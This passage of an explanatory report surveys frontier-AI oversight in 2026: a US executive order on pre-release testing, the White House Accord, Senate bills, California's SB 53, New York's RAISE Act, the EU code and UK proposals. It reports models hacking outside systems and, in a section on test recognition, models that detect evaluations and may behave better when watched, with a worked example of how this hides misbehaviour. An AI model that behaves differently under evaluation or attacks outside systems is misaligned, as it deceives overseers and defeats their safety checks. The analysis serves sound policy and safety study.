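Federal law does not require developers to sign such an agreement, fix what the testers find or wait for them to finish. No statute establishes the Center either. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in its present form, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a later secretary could presumably close it.

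### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump gave testing a more formal structure in Executive Order 14409, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The main change was to how long the government gets early access. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

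The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out computer attacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on crosses that threshold.
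3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The threshold determines which models the government wants to examine. A developer can still immediately release a model that scores far above it, because the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The benchmark covers only computer attacks, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses would not be "covered".

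Early access can be useful even without a pass mark. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs a water company, a few weeks' notice gives the company time to fix them before criminals can use the same model. How much this helps depends on how fast the company can make repairs. The 30 days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer the government much less.

A secret benchmark, like the hidden data on NIST's test platform, keeps developers from training their models on the questions, but outsiders can't judge whether the benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

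The order doesn't penalise companies that stay out, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that such companies may find it harder to win government contracts or to become trusted partners themselves. This could matter more than a fine to a developer that sells to the military.

### A framework that nobody outside has seen

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House finalised it in August but had not published it by 10 September. It was still unpublished on 6 October, when two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). No public version appears to have been released by early December.

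Senators had complained about secrecy even before the framework was finished. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), a press release issued by Senator Mark Warner's office on 4 August, criticises the administration's "haphazard responses" to models from Anthropic and OpenAI and its "opaque standards" for judging whether a model threatens national security. All five senators behind the letter are Democrats and have political reasons to find fault, but the administration could answer much of the complaint by publishing the procedure and keeping only the test questions secret. A developer preparing its first frontier model needs to know whom to contact, how long the review takes and what happens if it disputes the result, and publishing this information would not help an attacker.

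### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX-owned xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing": technical safety controls, an internal team that monitors safety, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the company's board.

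Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties, and at first it had no dates either. The companies agreed on dates with the White House's AI task force, which the administration announced on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
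| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance |

A company can meet the first two deadlines by assigning some staff and signing a contract. As Stan notes, there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. Oddly, the auditor also arrives a month before the standards are due. Since each company writes its own standards, the auditor may only be checking whether the company follows them. This is still useful because companies sometimes ignore their own rules, but it does not tell a customer whether the rules are strict enough.

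There is some reason to doubt the value of an internal safety team without independent power. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The outside auditor and the board committee could help if they hear such warnings directly and can report them to someone other than the executives who dismissed them.

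The signatories disagree about how far the accord goes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text leaves room for later legislation, and Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes its statement that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

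### The bill that one senator blocked

Earlier on the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, tried to pass a law that would have made safety review compulsory. His bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have had to:

- give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release
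- put a safety plan in place
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security

Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked the bill by objecting. Because one objection is enough, the episode doesn't show how many senators opposed it. Warner has promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

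An earlier bill, which Warner published in July, defined a frontier model by its ability, with or without modification, to perform tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes what appears to be the same bill. Under that bill, developers would have had to give the NSA the files needed to run a model, and the NSA would have had 21 days to test it. But the developer could have released the model even if the NSA hadn't finished, and the bill didn't provide a way to resolve disputes over the results.

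Other proposals would go further. In September, a group of senators was considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the morning of the signing (Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026)). "Reasonable steps" would have raised the same difficulty as Colorado's "reasonable care", although a single national regulator might have defined the term sooner than courts could.

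Under a House draft, the Center would license "independent verification organizations" to look for serious safety incidents. A developer that failed to report a hazard these auditors found would face a penalty of $1 million per violation. Licensing improves on the accord because an auditor that wants to keep its licence has a reason not to please its client.

### Three sets of binding rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, was the first American law of its kind. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, follows it closely. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet them.

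| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Computation used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Annual revenue, for the main duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | No minimum |
| Developer's safety rules | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Give to the AI Office and follow |
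| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

The thresholds count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations and about three days to reach 10²⁵. A developer knows the total in advance, so there is little room for dispute about whether a model crosses the threshold. But the total does not measure how dangerous the model is. A smaller model trained specifically to find software flaws could be better at hacking than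 a large general one and still fall below the threshold. Warner's July definition and the June order avoid this problem because they are based on what a model can do, but someone has to test the model to find out whether the rules apply.

The American laws also deal only with extreme harm. SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It wouldn't cover a chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice.

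More states may adopt the same approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks and lists measures in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. Congress could override all of these, and the president's December 2025 order also targets state AI laws.

### A rule that its author can change

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what level of dangerous ability would concern it and how it would respond. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and discloses how far outsiders took part in them. The law doesn't set the level of danger at which a developer must stop.

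A developer might promise in its framework to run a test in which forty people without training in biology try to plan laboratory work, half with the model and half with only a search engine. It might also promise not to release the model if the group with the model scores more than 10% higher. If that group scores 15% higher and the developer releases the model anyway, it has broken the law, and the attorney general can sue. A rival that promises only to "consider the results of appropriate evaluations" could legally release its model after the same result, as long as it had considered that result.

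The law therefore gives companies a reason to make vague promises. It also lets the first developer change its limit from 10% to 20%, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publication discourages this somewhat, because journalists, customers and competitors would see that the company had relaxed its rule just as a model was about to break it. Under the NIST framework, an organisation can change its risk tolerance without telling anyone.

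In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with a high capacity for computer attacks. OpenAI replied that it had complied because, in its reading, the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had written the disputed rule itself. If a company's own reading always prevails, the duty to follow its framework is very weak.

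The EU's code leaves developers less freedom. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from industry and others, and it requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. The developer must normally involve outside evaluators and give the AI Office a report on the model before release. It still sets its own acceptable level of risk, but must justify that level to the office, which can challenge it. European officials can do more about a developer's rules than Californian officials can, but the public may see only a summary of them, which is less than Californians can read.

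OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Refusing is legal because the Act, not the code, binds developers, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

### Fines and action so far

No fine under any of the three regimes appears to be publicly known. New York's duties have not yet taken effect, and California's attorney general has not announced a case. The Commission's furthest step has been the information requests it made in September.

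California's fines would be small for these companies. If releasing a model a week earlier brings a developer an extra $100 million, a $1 million fine cancels out less than two hours of that gain. The attorney general could seek fines for several violations, and a lawsuit would embarrass a company planning to sell shares to the public. Even so, a developer that cared only about money would not delay a profitable release to avoid a single fine. The EU's maximum fine, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, is a much stronger deterrent.

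Large fines can't make up for a weak standard, however. In California, a developer that follows its own lax rules pays no fine, however high the maximum. In Europe, the Commission could argue that a developer's rules fall short of the AI Act, but it has a small staff and would have to choose such cases carefully.

### Why a passed test is weak evidence

The hospital triage program from earlier sections has one job, so the hospital can test it on records of patients like those it will assess. A frontier model has no such list of uses. Customers may use the same model to write a school essay, control a company's email and look for flaws in a bank's software, and they will connect it to tools that didn't exist when testers examined it. The rule of three needs a fair sample of real use, which testers can't draw when some of the uses don't exist yet.

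Tests for dangerous abilities can also make a model look safer than it is. A model passes these tests by failing at a task, and it may fail because the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too few attempts.

The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. For a model that succeeds at a particular computer attack one time in ten, the chance of ten straight failures, if the attempts are independent, is

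0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So testers who had the model try ten times would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing it fail every time, while a criminal who had it try 50 times would have a 99.5% chance of at least one success. Testers can reduce the problem by making more attempts and spending as much on each as a serious attacker would. But they have a few weeks to test, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

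### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is valid only if it shows how the model will behave in ordinary use. If the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, the test shows only how it behaves in tests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which examines frontier models, describes one of its tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

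A simple calculation shows how badly this could distort a result. Imagine a model that never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 96% of test cases and in 10% of real ones. Its rates of misbehaviour are then

in tests: 0.04 × 1% = 0.04%

in real use: 0.90 × 1% = 0.9%

A thousand test cases would produce no failures about two times in three. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.3% for the failure rate, although the true rate in real use would be three times that. Running more tests of the same kind would not help much, because the model would detect that nearly all of them were tests too.

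The 96% figure doesn't prove that this happened, because it includes cases in which the model considered the possibility without being convinced, and considering it may not have changed the model's behaviour. If a model is just as suspicious during ordinary work, its behaviour in tests could still be a good guide. The relevant measure is the difference between the two settings, which can't be calculated from the suspicion rate in tests alone.

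Researchers have some ways to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. They can build tests from records of real work, which give the model fewer signs that it is being tested, and compare how often it mentions a test across settings. They can also suppress the model's internal signals that represent awareness of being tested. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. A regulator that accepted test results as proof of safety would need to ask for checks like these. None of the three binding regimes limits how often a model may recognise its tests.

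### Should review be compulsory?

These problems partly support the case for voluntary review. If nobody knows how to measure a frontier model's safety well, a legal pass mark could do harm, because developers would train their models to meet it and customers would trust the result too much. A voluntary arrangement also lets testers replace a bad method within weeks, much faster than Congress could.

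Supporters also worry about who would hold the power. Cruz said that Warner's bill would give the safety board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". This concern is serious because an official who can delay one company's model can help its rival. The senators' complaint about haphazard treatment supports his concern, since the administration they criticise would run a compulsory system. Court appeals and published reasons for each decision would reduce the danger but slow the process.

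Cruz and the Trump administration also point to competition with China. A 45-day wait is a long delay when developers release new models every few months. Defenders would have to wait too, when they could otherwise use a new model to repair their systems. The technology lobby group NetChoice fears that audits and data-sharing would expose trade secrets. That problem seems easier to solve, since the June order already provides for confidentiality when companies share models with the government.

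Supporters of compulsory review answer that companies can't be expected to restrain themselves when restraint is expensive. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether firms "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of the value of their shares. According to Basu, Anthropic warns investors in its draft prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". By Shavell's reasoning, the threat of lawsuits is least effective against harm on that scale, because no company could pay for it.

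A common rule would also help developers that want to be careful. A company that delays a release by a month on its own may lose customers to one that doesn't, but if both must wait, neither is at a disadvantage. This may be partly why technology executives themselves want regulation; PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports their calls for it. Compulsory rules would also reach companies that sign no voluntary agreement, which matters because the least cautious developer has the least reason to volunteer and its models most need examining.

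Mandatory testing has support in both parties. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, has called for it before models are released, on national security grounds. His colleague Thom Tillis suggested a milder measure, a certification similar to the international standards for quality management. This would be easy to introduce, but, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it wouldn't show that a model is safe.

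The weakness of current tests is a better argument against requiring models to pass them than against requiring developers to give testers access. Testers can't improve their methods without models to examine, and a report of a serious incident is useful even if earlier tests were poor. A law could require access and incident reports now, and let developers decide whether to release their models until better tests exist. The public would then depend on the developer's judgment when testers found something alarming, so the law would also need an emergency power to stop a release, with quick review by a judge.

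### Britain's call for an international agreement

The UK AI Security Institute also tests models before release by agreement with developers. Levi and colleagues describe the British arrangement as more institutionalised than the American one, though equally voluntary.

On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. His office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated these principles should come before a British law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for one in September.

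An international agreement would address the fear of falling behind better than any national law. The United States and China both belong to the G20, and each would find it easier to accept a 45-day review if the other did too. But each country would want proof that its rival was holding its models back, and inspectors can't count AI models the way they count missiles. The American government has just chosen voluntary pledges for its own companies, so it seems unlikely to accept binding checks from abroad within a year.

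The proposal could still be useful on a smaller scale. Countries that disagree about licences might, for example, agree to report serious incidents to one another in a common format, because each would learn about dangers it hadn't seen. Britain could also strengthen its own checks without waiting for other countries, by requiring developers to give the institute early access to any frontier model they sell in Britain. Some developers might then release their models later there than elsewhere, and the government would have to decide whether the testing was worth the delay.
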